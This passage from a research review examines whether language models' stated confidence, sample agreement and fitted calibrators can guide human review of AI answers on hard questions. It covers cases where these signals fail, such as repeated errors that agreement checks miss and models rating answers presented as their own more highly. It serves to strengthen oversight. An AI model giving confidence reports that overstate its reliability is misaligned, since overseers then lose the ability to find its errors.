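| GPT-4o | chat | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.604 | 0% |
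| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.782 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | chat | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.874 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | chat | 59.9% | 48.4% | 0.941 | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | chat | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.996 | 0% |

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, had an average coefficient of 0.168, compared with 0.732 for chat models. If the best achievable chance of success drops by 50 points, overconfidence rises by about 8 points for reasoning models and 37 points for chat models. Claude Haiku 3 stated an average confidence of about 80% and showed no tendency to go lower on harder questions. The correlation between confidence and the true chance of success averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. Chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, compared with 61% for reasoning models. This rounding produces many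 ties, which makes it harder to choose the least certain answers for review.

It is less clear that reasoning made the difference. The study classes Gemini 2.5 Flash as a chat model, but its coefficient is in the range of the reasoning models. It also solved 96.5% of the logic puzzles that Michael and colleagues took from a law school admission test, the same share as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 are classed as reasoning models but solved only 42% and 45%, not far above GPT-4o's 36%. The two labels therefore don't reliably show how much reasoning each model did. The Claude Sonnets are also newer than most of the chat models, so the gap between the groups may partly reflect progress between model generations.

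Some models may also have memorised the answers, since the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 search the models' written reasoning for signs of the table values. It found strong signs in 22% of all answers, and in 50% to 72% of those from the three reasoning models made by other companies. A model that knows the odds is right to state them, but when it attempts a new proof it won't have memorised success rates to rely on.

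The researchers then repeated the analysis using only answers that showed no sign of the table. The average coefficients barely changed, at 0.197 and 0.728. However, o3 had only 36 answers left, and its coefficient rose from 0.189 to 0.412. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 45 and 35 answers left. The Claude Sonnets are better evidence because they kept 692 and 483 answers, with coefficients of 0.177 and 0.264. Good sensitivity to difficulty therefore doesn't seem to depend on having memorised the table.

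LifeEval probably shows models at their best in one respect, because the question states the radius, and a guess is obviously less likely to land within one year than within twenty. Nothing comparable signals a subtle mistake in a long calculation. LifeEval's difficulty is also unusual because it comes from chance. Even a perfect forecaster would fail most of the one-year questions, whereas a better model could solve a hard mathematics problem. Michael and colleagues caution that results from a single type of question may not carry over to other tasks.

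### The same questions can be hard for one model and easy for another

Michael and colleagues also tested models on five ordinary question sets. Across all the sets, models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. On school-level science and reading-comprehension questions, where accuracy was mostly above 90%, every model except Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident.

The law school logic puzzles are more revealing because accuracy on them varied widely between models. GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 86% but got 36% right, so it was overconfident by 50 points. o3 stated an average of 82% and got 97% right, so it was underconfident by 15. An overseer who saw only the confidence scores would have had no reason to trust one model more than the other. The comparison rests on just 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the researchers dropped every question that any model failed to answer in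 a usable format.

A model's average confidence can be a poor guide to how hard it finds a test. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level, following the design of a 2008 psychology experiment by Don Moore and Paul Healy. The models showed the hard-easy effect, as people do, but their confidence changed somewhat less with difficulty than people's did. Llama and Claude gave much the same confidence whatever their accuracy. The human figures come from the 2008 experiment, whose exact questions Xu and colleagues could not obtain, so part of the difference may be due to the questions.

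### Asking for confidence before the answer

Xu and colleagues suspected that producing an answer interferes with judging it. To avoid this, their method, answer-free confidence estimation, uses two separate prompts. Given the first, the model estimates how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, without answering any of them. Given the second, it answers the questions.

They compared this with two other methods. In the usual one, the model states its confidence with each answer. In the other, a quiz, the model answers ten questions and then estimates how many it got right. The quiz is the fairer comparison because it also asks for one estimate per ten questions. The table shows calibration error in percentage points for two subjects, one where the models got about 90% or more of the questions right and one where they got between 24% and 43% right.

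| Model and subject | Confidence with each answer | Estimate after answering ten | Estimate before answering ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, college biology | 1.4 | 5.0 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, expert physics | 47.0 | 45.6 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, college biology | 4.2 | 7.9 | 17.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, expert physics | 55.6 | 65.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o, college biology | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o, expert physics | 43.4 | 32.2 | 21.1 |

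Asking for confidence before the answer reduced every model's calibration error on expert physics, but greatly increased Llama's and Claude's on college biology. Simply lowering all confidence would have the same effect, because it would correct overconfidence on hard questions and create underconfidence on easy ones. Only GPT-4o's confidence became clearly more sensitive to difficulty.

The paper overstates the gain for GPT-4o. It reports that average calibration error fell by 58.4% compared with the usual method, but its results table swaps the averages for GPT-4o and Claude, so that reduction is Claude's. Recalculating the averages from the nine individual tests gives a fall from 23.2 to 13.2 points for GPT-4o, or 43%.

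The larger drawback for an overseer is that the method gives one number for ten questions. It might show that a batch of work is riskier than usual, but it can't show which of the ten answers to read. The number also depends on more than the task. When Xu and colleagues told the models to take the role of a layperson, the models stated lower confidence than in the role of an expert, although their accuracy was similar.

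### How Humanity's Last Exam measures confidence

The best-known figures on overconfidence at the limit of models' abilities come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists (Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*). The questions range from translating a Roman-era tombstone to advanced algebra, and 41% are mathematics.

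Contributors competed for a $500,000 prize pool, and their questions were first tested on several leading models of the time. Questions with exact answers went forward only if the models failed them, and multiple-choice questions went forward if the models did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts. Experts with graduate degrees then reviewed and refined them in two rounds.

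In the test itself, a prompt asks the model for its reasoning, a final answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares the answer with the key. The organisers report a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers before averaging:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

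Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so this error is never smaller than the expected calibration error for the same groups. It is also never smaller than the model's overconfidence, so adding it to the model's accuracy gives an upper limit on the model's average confidence, which the leaderboard doesn't report.

The table shows a selection of the 55 entries on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in autumn 2026. The names of several models from the first half of the year come from Wikipedia's article on the exam.

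| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Ceiling on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
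| Second place | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
| First place | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |

Fewer calibration results are available for the newest models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 46.1%, but its entry doesn't list a calibration error. Attention has also moved to HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions that the organisers released in September 2026. In October, Scale Labs listed a best score of 60.6% on it and 53.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but gave no calibration errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, reached 80.2%.

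### Why the calibration error falls as accuracy rises

In August 2025, the top model in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* ranking had 25.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 50. A year later, the top model had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39. The rise in accuracy could have lowered the calibration error even if the models' confidence had not changed.

A model's calibration error can shrink because it answers more questions correctly, even if it stays just as confident in its wrong answers. Suppose a model states 92% confidence in every answer, however hard the question. At 2.7% accuracy, its calibration error would be 89 points, the same as GPT-4o's. At 54.8% accuracy, the error would be 37 points, close to the current leader's, and at 80% accuracy it would be 12 points.

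The last column gives the highest average confidence each model could have had, which helps show where confidence has really come down. This limit is between 91% and 94% for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Muse Spark and the first-place model, so all four could have the same average confidence even though their accuracy differs by as much as 52 points. The limit is about 75% for GPT-5 and 67% for the second-place model.

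Comparing models of equal accuracy avoids the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the second-placed model both got about 46% of the questions right, but their calibration errors were 51 and 20. The calibration errors of Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 differ by 17 points at nearly the same accuracy. Han (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, had already noticed that o3 and o4-mini had much lower calibration errors than earlier reasoning models. Developers have evidently found ways to make models less confident on questions like these. But calibration error doesn't show whether models are less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

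### How selecting failed questions creates overconfidence

The exam is a poor test of whether difficulty causes overconfidence because of how the organisers chose the questions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, states 80% confidence each time and gets 800 right. If an examiner keeps only the 200 questions it got wrong, the model has 0% accuracy on them and a calibration error of 80 percentage points, which comes entirely from the examiner's selection.

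This could cause much of the calibration error of GPT-4o and other models of its generation. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. The scores are above zero mainly because models answer inconsistently and sometimes guess right on another try.

The selection can affect newer models' results even though those models played no part in it. Suppose a second model also states 80% on every answer and gets 800 of the 1,000 questions right. If its errors were independent of the first model's, about 40 of them would fall among the 200 retained questions. It would then score 80% on the exam and look calibrated. If the two models shared 120 errors, the second would score only 40% and look overconfident by 40 points. Models that learned from similar text may well share many errors, so a newer model's result reflects both its own overconfidence and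 its similarity to older models.

Later changes to the exam can repeat the effect. In September 2026, the organisers replaced some easy questions in HLE-Rolling, a revised version of the exam, with harder ones from their private set. If "easy" means that current models answered them correctly, the replacement again removes successes and keeps failures. Errors in the answer key also increase measured overconfidence, because they lower measured accuracy while confidence stays the same.

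The exam is still useful to an overseer who gives a model only problems that earlier models failed. The exam's questions were selected the same way, so the overseer should expect the same kind of overconfidence. But the exam can't show that a model would be equally overconfident on hard problems selected in other ways.

The rejected questions could help separate the effects of selection and difficulty. Researchers could ask the original models for their confidence on every submitted question, including those the models got right. If the models were well calibrated on the full set, selection would explain their overconfidence on the exam. If they were overconfident on the full set too, and more so on questions that specialists had independently rated as harder, difficulty would be the better explanation. It is easier to choose the questions with one group of models and test another, but the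 questions would still be selected for errors that both groups make.

There is some evidence of a difficulty effect even when questions aren't selected because a model failed them. Xu and colleagues sorted questions by educational level. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95% in high-school biology to 35% in expert chemistry, and its calibration error rose from 3 to 49 points. However, the questions at the two levels also differed in subject and style.

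LifeEval removes these differences and comes closest to isolating difficulty. The radius was set before any model answered, so no model's failures influenced which questions were hard. The life tables give the exact chance of success, so bad luck can't explain low scores. The 25-point overconfidence on the one-year questions must therefore come from how the models set their confidence. Part of it could still arise because noisy evidence pulls any judge's estimates towards an average. If that average is the true one for this test, the pull can't explain all of the overconfidence, because the chat models' mean confidence (66.5%) exceeded their mean success (52.8%).

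LifeEval can't test whether a model is less confident on the questions it gets wrong than on equally hard ones it gets right. Nearly all the models' guesses were close to the best available, so on any one question a more confident answer was hardly more likely to be right than a less confident one.

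## Whether confidence still separates right from wrong answers on hard questions

For review, error discrimination matters more than calibration. If a model is too confident by about the same amount on every answer, an overseer can correct for this by raising the review threshold. Suppose the overseer wants to review every answer that has less than an 80% chance of being right, and past cases show that the model's confidence runs 15 points too high. The overseer can then review every answer with confidence below 95%. But if wrong answers get the same confidence as right ones, no threshold helps, because any threshold lets through the same share of wrong answers as right ones.

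A badly calibrated model can still rank its answers well. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Microsoft-Decision-1 was markedly overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.331, but its AUROC was 0.811.

Confidence can also be well calibrated on average and still separate right from wrong answers poorly. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages and corrected their confidence separately for each language. The correction cut calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05 but didn't change the order of the answers when ranked by confidence. Grimbly also calculated the share of questions a model could answer without review while keeping its error rate no higher than in English. That share was about 7.5% both before and after the correction, whereas a perfect ranking of the same answers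 would have allowed 51%.

### o3's confidence compared with random numbers

A model can have a low calibration error on a hard test even if its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. OpenAI's o3 looked much better calibrated than earlier models on Humanity's Last Exam, so Han checked whether its confidence carried any information. Han replaced each model's confidence values with random numbers from 0 to 100 and left the answers unchanged.

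| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 45 |

Replacing o1's stated confidence with random numbers would have cut its calibration error by almost half, because random numbers average 50, which is closer to o1's accuracy of 8% than its usual high confidence was. o3's confidence was spread almost evenly over the whole scale, as random numbers would be, and its calibration error was not significantly better than that of random confidence. Han also sorted o3's answers into ten levels of stated confidence and found no clear rise in accuracy from the lowest level to the highest. Han doesn't report an AUROC, but this flat pattern suggests one not far above 0.5.

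o3's confidence did contain some information about difficulty. On GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems, o3 got 96.7% right with an average confidence of 84%, compared with 55% on the exam. Someone who mixed the two tests together would find that low confidence predicts errors quite well, although it barely does so within the exam.

The result depends partly on the prompt. When Han also asked o3 to explain its confidence score, its average confidence on GSM8K rose to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24 to 9. Han did not try this prompt on the exam.

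### How mixing easy and hard questions raises AUROC

Suppose a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions. Its confidence depends only on whether the question looks easy or hard.

| Questions | Right | Wrong | Confidence in every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 100 hard | 20 | 80 | 0.5 |

The 110 right and 90 wrong answers make 9,900 pairs. In 7,200 of them, the right answer is to an easy question and the wrong one is to a hard question, so the right answer has the higher confidence. In 2,500 pairs, both questions are equally difficult and the confidence values tie. In the other 200, the wrong answer has the higher confidence. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC across all questions is (7,200 + 1,250)/9,900 = 0.85, but it is 0.5 among the easy questions and 0.5 among the hard ones.

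In general, if $w$ is the share of pairs in which both questions have the same difficulty,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different}}$$

where $A_{\text{same}}$ is the AUROC for those pairs and $A_{\text{different}}$ is the AUROC for the rest. In the example this is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.97 = 0.85. On a test with only one level of difficulty, $w$ is 1 and the second term disappears. Confidence can no longer gain anything from telling easy questions from hard ones.

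Reviewers with time to read half of the 200 answers would read all the hard ones and find 80 of the 90 errors. If the overseer later uses the model only for hard questions and reviewers can still read half of the answers, they would find about 40 of every 80 errors, the same as if they picked answers at random.

Real models show a milder version of this pattern. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions many times each, and computed four measures of certainty from the models' token probabilities. For every model and measure, certainty was better at identifying which questions a model usually got right than which of its answers to the same question were right. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures were close to chance at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the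 same question. Information about difficulty appeared early in a response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end.

However, comparing answers to the same question is a stricter test than a reviewer needs, because a reviewer usually sees one answer to each of many questions. Two questions may be equally hard for most people or models, but the model in use may be better at one of them. A confidence score that picks up this difference is still valuable.

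### Confidence on the hardest questions

Grimbly compares different questions of similar difficulty, which is closer to the reviewer's problem. The study tried to explain why confidence, measured by token probability, ranked answers much better in English than in African languages. On AfriMMLU, a set of 500 exam questions professionally translated from English, the average AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Either the models' confidence was less informative in the African languages, or the models found the questions harder in those languages.

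To separate these explanations, Grimbly needed a measure of difficulty that did not come from the models under test. The English questions belong to a widely used older test for which the results of up to 5,226 other open models are public. Grimbly scored each question by the share of those models that got it wrong, and then matched the languages in two ways:

- **Equal accuracy.** Starting from the hardest English question, Grimbly added easier ones until the model's accuracy in English matched its accuracy in the African languages. The gap in AUROC almost disappeared.
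- **Equal difficulty.** Grimbly divided the questions into ten groups by difficulty, calculated AUROC for English and for the African languages within each group, and averaged over the groups. The gap narrowed only from 0.22 to 0.19.

The first result arises because confidence also ranks answers poorly on hard questions in English. On the hardest tenth of questions, AUROC in English was 0.54, lower than the 0.60 for all questions in the African languages.

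The second comparison is inconclusive because models still got fewer questions right in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty. Across models and difficulty groups, the gap in AUROC had a correlation of 0.86 with the gap in accuracy and was close to zero where accuracy was equal. A question that is easy in English may be hard for the same model in Wolof, and how well confidence separates right from wrong answers seems to depend on how hard the question is for that model in that language.

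Low accuracy does not by itself reduce AUROC. When Grimbly randomly deleted correct English answers until accuracy matched the African-language level, the AUROC gap between them stayed the same. AUROC fell because the mix of remaining questions changed.

Part of the drop is unavoidable on multiple-choice tests, because some right answers are lucky guesses. In a version of the analysis with ten models, AUROC on the hardest tenth was again 0.54 and accuracy was 31%. Suppose that the models knew a share $k$ of these answers and guessed among the four options on the rest:

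$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.31, \qquad k = 0.08$$

About three-quarters of the right answers would then be guesses, and no confidence score can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Even if a model's confidence perfectly identified which answers were guesses, its AUROC would be only 0.63. Lucky guesses are much rarer on problems with open answers, such as proofs, so AUROC may fall less there.

The result also depends on how an evaluator selects hard questions. Grimbly repeated the analysis with a difficulty score based on the errors of the other models in the study instead of the thousands of older ones. With ten models, AUROC on the hardest tenth fell to 0.37, meaning the models tended to be more confident when they were wrong, and accuracy fell to 16%, below random guessing. Seven of the ten models belong to the Qwen family and probably share many errors, so this score selects questions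 that related models get wrong together. An overseer who gives a model only the problems that related models failed could see the same reversal.

### Evidence that confidence still ranks answers on hard tasks

Results are better for newer and more capable models. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5 397B and two Gemini Flash models on nine sets of tasks. Each model solved a task, criticised its own solution and then stated its confidence.

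To hold difficulty constant, they sorted the tasks into four levels by how many of the other three models had solved each one. They then compared right and wrong answers only within a level and combined the results. The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence for some of the tests, averaged over the four models.

| Test | All answers | Difficulty held constant |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.815 | 0.817 |
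| SuperGPQA (exam questions in specialist subjects) | 0.665 | 0.682 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 0.845 | 0.746 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 0.702 | 0.660 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.769 | 0.720 |
| AppWorld (tasks across several apps) | 0.717 | 0.704 |
| Average of all nine tests | 0.765 | 0.736 |

The average fell by only 0.03. If confidence reflected only difficulty, the last column would be close to 0.5. The largest drop in the table was 0.10, on olympiad problems, but even there confidence kept much of its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones.

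Four levels of difficulty are coarse, so tasks within each level probably still differed in difficulty. The combined figures also don't show how well confidence separated right from wrong answers on the tasks that all three other models failed, which would be the closest match to the hardest tenth in Grimbly's study. Still, the gap between 0.74 and 0.54 is large. One likely reason is that the models in Zhang and colleagues' test wrote out and criticised their work before giving their confidence, whereas Grimbly's main measure was the probability of a single letter, with no reasoning before it.

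Confidence can still separate right from wrong answers when accuracy is low. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 32% of the tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.896. Zhang and colleagues attribute such results to how visible failures are. In ScienceWorld, the record of what the model did partly shows whether it succeeded. In AppWorld, a failed attempt can look successful. For example, a model may order groceries for the wrong day while every command reports success. Qwen3.5's AUROC there was only 0.583. Confidence is therefore most informative about failures that leave a trace in the model's own work, which a subtle mistake in a long proof may not do.

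An AUROC above 0.5 also doesn't guarantee that a review system can use the confidence score. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68 for small models that gave maximum confidence on all but 3% to 13% of responses. The ranking came from those lower-confidence responses, so once reviewers had read them, they could only choose among the rest at random.

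### Why sample agreement misses repeated errors

Unlike stated confidence, sample agreement doesn't rely on a model's report about itself, but it can still mislead because a model can repeat the same mistake, as in the Tay Bridge example. If 95% of its replies give 1878 instead of 1879, ten replies will all give 1878 in about 60% of trials (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Taking a thousand replies would measure the 95% more precisely, but the wrong answer would still look safe.

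The developers of one well-known method based on repeated answers recognised this limit. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper from 2024, Farquhar and colleagues grouped a model's replies by meaning and measured how widely they spread:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of replies with meaning $k$. Replies that split evenly between two meanings give an entropy of 0.69. Replies that all mean the same thing give 0, the lowest possible value, whether they are right or wrong. The paper addressed only arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. It excluded cases where a model is consistently wrong because it learned a common misconception from its training data. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said the method would not catch consistent mistakes and that the most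 dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and school science questions. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further replies to the same question all had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between replies, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

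They also tested whether other confidence scores could separate each type of error from right answers. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions.

| Method | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
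| Probe trained on science questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy scores low almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected the repeated errors for having replies that agree. The rows for token probability and probes are more informative, because these methods also did worse on repeated errors even though they don't measure agreement between replies. Mistakes that a model makes every time thus tend to be harder for these methods to distinguish from correct answers too.

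A different model may not make the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a probe on a second model raised the AUROC in the last row from 0.79 to 0.87.

Varying the prompt may help less than varying the model. Ding used runs from 53 students who each wrote their own prompts. On 28% of the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every student who tested it on that question. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version, was consistently wrong in this way on only 14%, even though its majority answers were right slightly more often.

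Reasoning makes errors rarer but also more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so that each model's weights stayed the same. Each model answered every problem eight times. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two wrong replies to the same problem match:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

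Here $n$ is the number of wrong replies and $n_a$ is the number that give the wrong answer $a$. If four of six wrong replies give 12 and the other two give 15, the chance is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5) = 0.47.

Turning reasoning on raised this chance in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.13. For the larger model on competition-style mathematics problems from the MATH-500 test, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The chance also rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data when Althoubi used only problems on which the model made at least two errors in both modes. This check matters because the models made fewer errors with reasoning on, so the remaining errors might have come from harder problems. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, so the evidence for an increase is that all of them were positive.

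The share of problems on which fewer than half of the replies were right fell from 37% to 14%, so an overseer would have many fewer errors to find. But the remaining wrong replies were more likely to agree with each other, so a review based on agreement would be more likely to miss them. Token probability was not a dependable substitute for agreement. In the smaller model, answers with a higher token probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on.

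### Models are more confident in answers presented as their own

Asking a model to judge its answer afterwards has a further weakness. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models general-knowledge questions with four options. They presented each option, unchanged, as either the model's own earlier answer or the user's, and then asked how confident the model was in it.

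Confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own rather than the user's, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence value. Since only one of the four options can be right, the four confidence values should add up to 100%. They totaled 198% to 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own and 135% to 243% when they appeared to be the user's. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, showed the same bias, with an 11-point difference when it stated its confidence as a percentage.

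The bias may also affect the ranking. The confidence values for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, and the bias sometimes added to the overlap. The model gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when they came from the user but up to 60% when they appeared to be its own. These figures cover every option, including many the model would never have chosen, so they don't directly measure how well confidence ranks the answers it would actually give. The questions were also not especially hard.

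Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a simple remedy, which is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking for a confidence. In their main test, this lowered calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average. They measured the benefit with calibration error and Brier scores, not AUROC, so it is unclear how much the change would help reviewers choose which answers to read.

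## How well confidence methods fitted on easier data carry over to harder or unfamiliar data

Developers can improve a confidence score by fitting it to answers that someone has marked right or wrong. This can work very well on new questions of the same kind. In one test with arithmetic word problems, it cut a model's calibration error from 0.62 to 0.06. But people can mark easy answers faster and more reliably than hard ones, so an overseer often has to use a fitted method on questions harder than those it was fitted on.

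### What developers fit

The simplest option leaves the model alone and fits a map that turns its raw score into a probability. Temperature scaling divides the model's logits (the numbers $z$ from which it computes token probabilities) by a constant $t$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/t}}$$

With two possible tokens and logits of 3 and 0, the first token has a probability of 95%. Dividing the logits by a temperature $t$ of 2 lowers this to 82%. The developer chooses the $t$ that makes the probabilities best match the marked answers.

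Isotonic regression is more flexible because it assumes only that the chance of being right never falls as the raw score rises. It fits the step function that never decreases and comes closest to the graded results. If 70% of answers with a score of 0.98 were right but only 66% of those with 0.99, it would assign 68% to both, given equal numbers of each. Methods like these change the scores but add no information about which answers are wrong, so the ranking stays much the same.

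A probe can change how answers are ranked by confidence because it reads the model's internal activations. In tests by Tan and colleagues, a probe trained on trivia did almost as well on science questions as one trained on science, though the gap between the two probes was wider on errors the model repeats every time.

Developers can also train the model itself to state better confidence. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) gives each answer the reward

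$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected penalty is $p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$, which is smallest when $c = p$. The reward therefore favours accurate confidence on the training questions, but it puts no direct pressure on confidence elsewhere.

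### Why a map fitted on easy questions fails on hard ones

A calibration map uses the fitting data to estimate how often answers with a given raw score are right. That frequency can change on other data even if the scores of right answers and of wrong answers are each distributed as before. Suppose a model gives a raw score of 0.9 to 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, on both easy and hard questions.

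| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 950 | 500 |
| Wrong answers | 150 | 1,000 |
| Right answers with score 0.9 | 570 | 300 |
| Wrong answers with score 0.9 | 30 | 200 |
| Share right at score 0.9 | 95% | 60% |

A map fitted on the easy set turns 0.9 into 95%. An overseer who releases these answers on the hard set expects one in twenty to be wrong, but two in five are. Bayes' rule shows where the change comes from. If $a$ is the model's accuracy and $s$ the score, then

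$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid s)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid s)} = \frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{P(s\mid\text{right})}{P(s\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The second factor is 0.6/0.2 = 3 in both sets. The first factor drops from 6.33 to 0.5, so the odds of being right fall from 19 to 1.5.

In this example, the ranking is as good on hard questions as on easy ones, and an overseer could correct the map knowing only the accuracy on the hard set. But the second factor can also shrink, as it did on the hardest questions in Grimbly's study, and changing the map cannot correct that.

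Underconfidence is less dangerous than overconfidence. A map fitted on the hard set would assign 60% confidence to easy answers that are right 95% of the time. Reviewers would waste time checking correct answers, but few errors would get through.

### Early tests on unfamiliar data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared many ways of estimating uncertainty in classification tasks when the test data differed from the training data. Estimates that were reliable on data like the training data did not necessarily stay reliable on the shifted data.

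Confidence methods can be fitted partly on unfamiliar data. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied a system that may decline to answer. Its main model was trained on one source of questions but tested on a mixture of that source and others unknown during training. They trained a separate calibrator to predict the model's errors, using familiar questions and questions from another known source. The calibrator used seven simple features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They hoped that learning how the model fails on one unfamiliar source would help the calibrator recognise failures on others.

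Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether a model could learn to predict its own success before answering. They had a model with 52 billion parameters answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone. On new trivia questions, these predictions were very well calibrated. They then tried this predictor on other tasks and compared it with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. They did not train either predictor on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

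| Task | Trained on trivia only: AUROC | Brier score | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained predictor ranked questions even better than on trivia, but it was poorly calibrated, with a Brier score more than four times that of the predictor that had seen arithmetic. On story completion, it gave low probabilities to almost everything. Most of its miscalibration on new tasks was underconfidence, which adds review time but doesn't hide errors.

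On GSM8K, which was harder for the model than the other tasks, the broader training improved the ranking but turned a mostly underconfident predictor into an overconfident one. Training on more kinds of task had corrected the predictor's general underconfidence without adjusting its confidence for how much harder these problems were.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether the predictor had learned which questions its own model can answer or just which questions are hard in general. They trained predictors for two models trained on different text, then looked at trivia questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. Each model's predicted chance of success was 5 to 7 percentage points higher on the questions that it alone got right, so the predictors had learned a little that was specific to each model.

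### Moving a map between GSM8K and GSMHard

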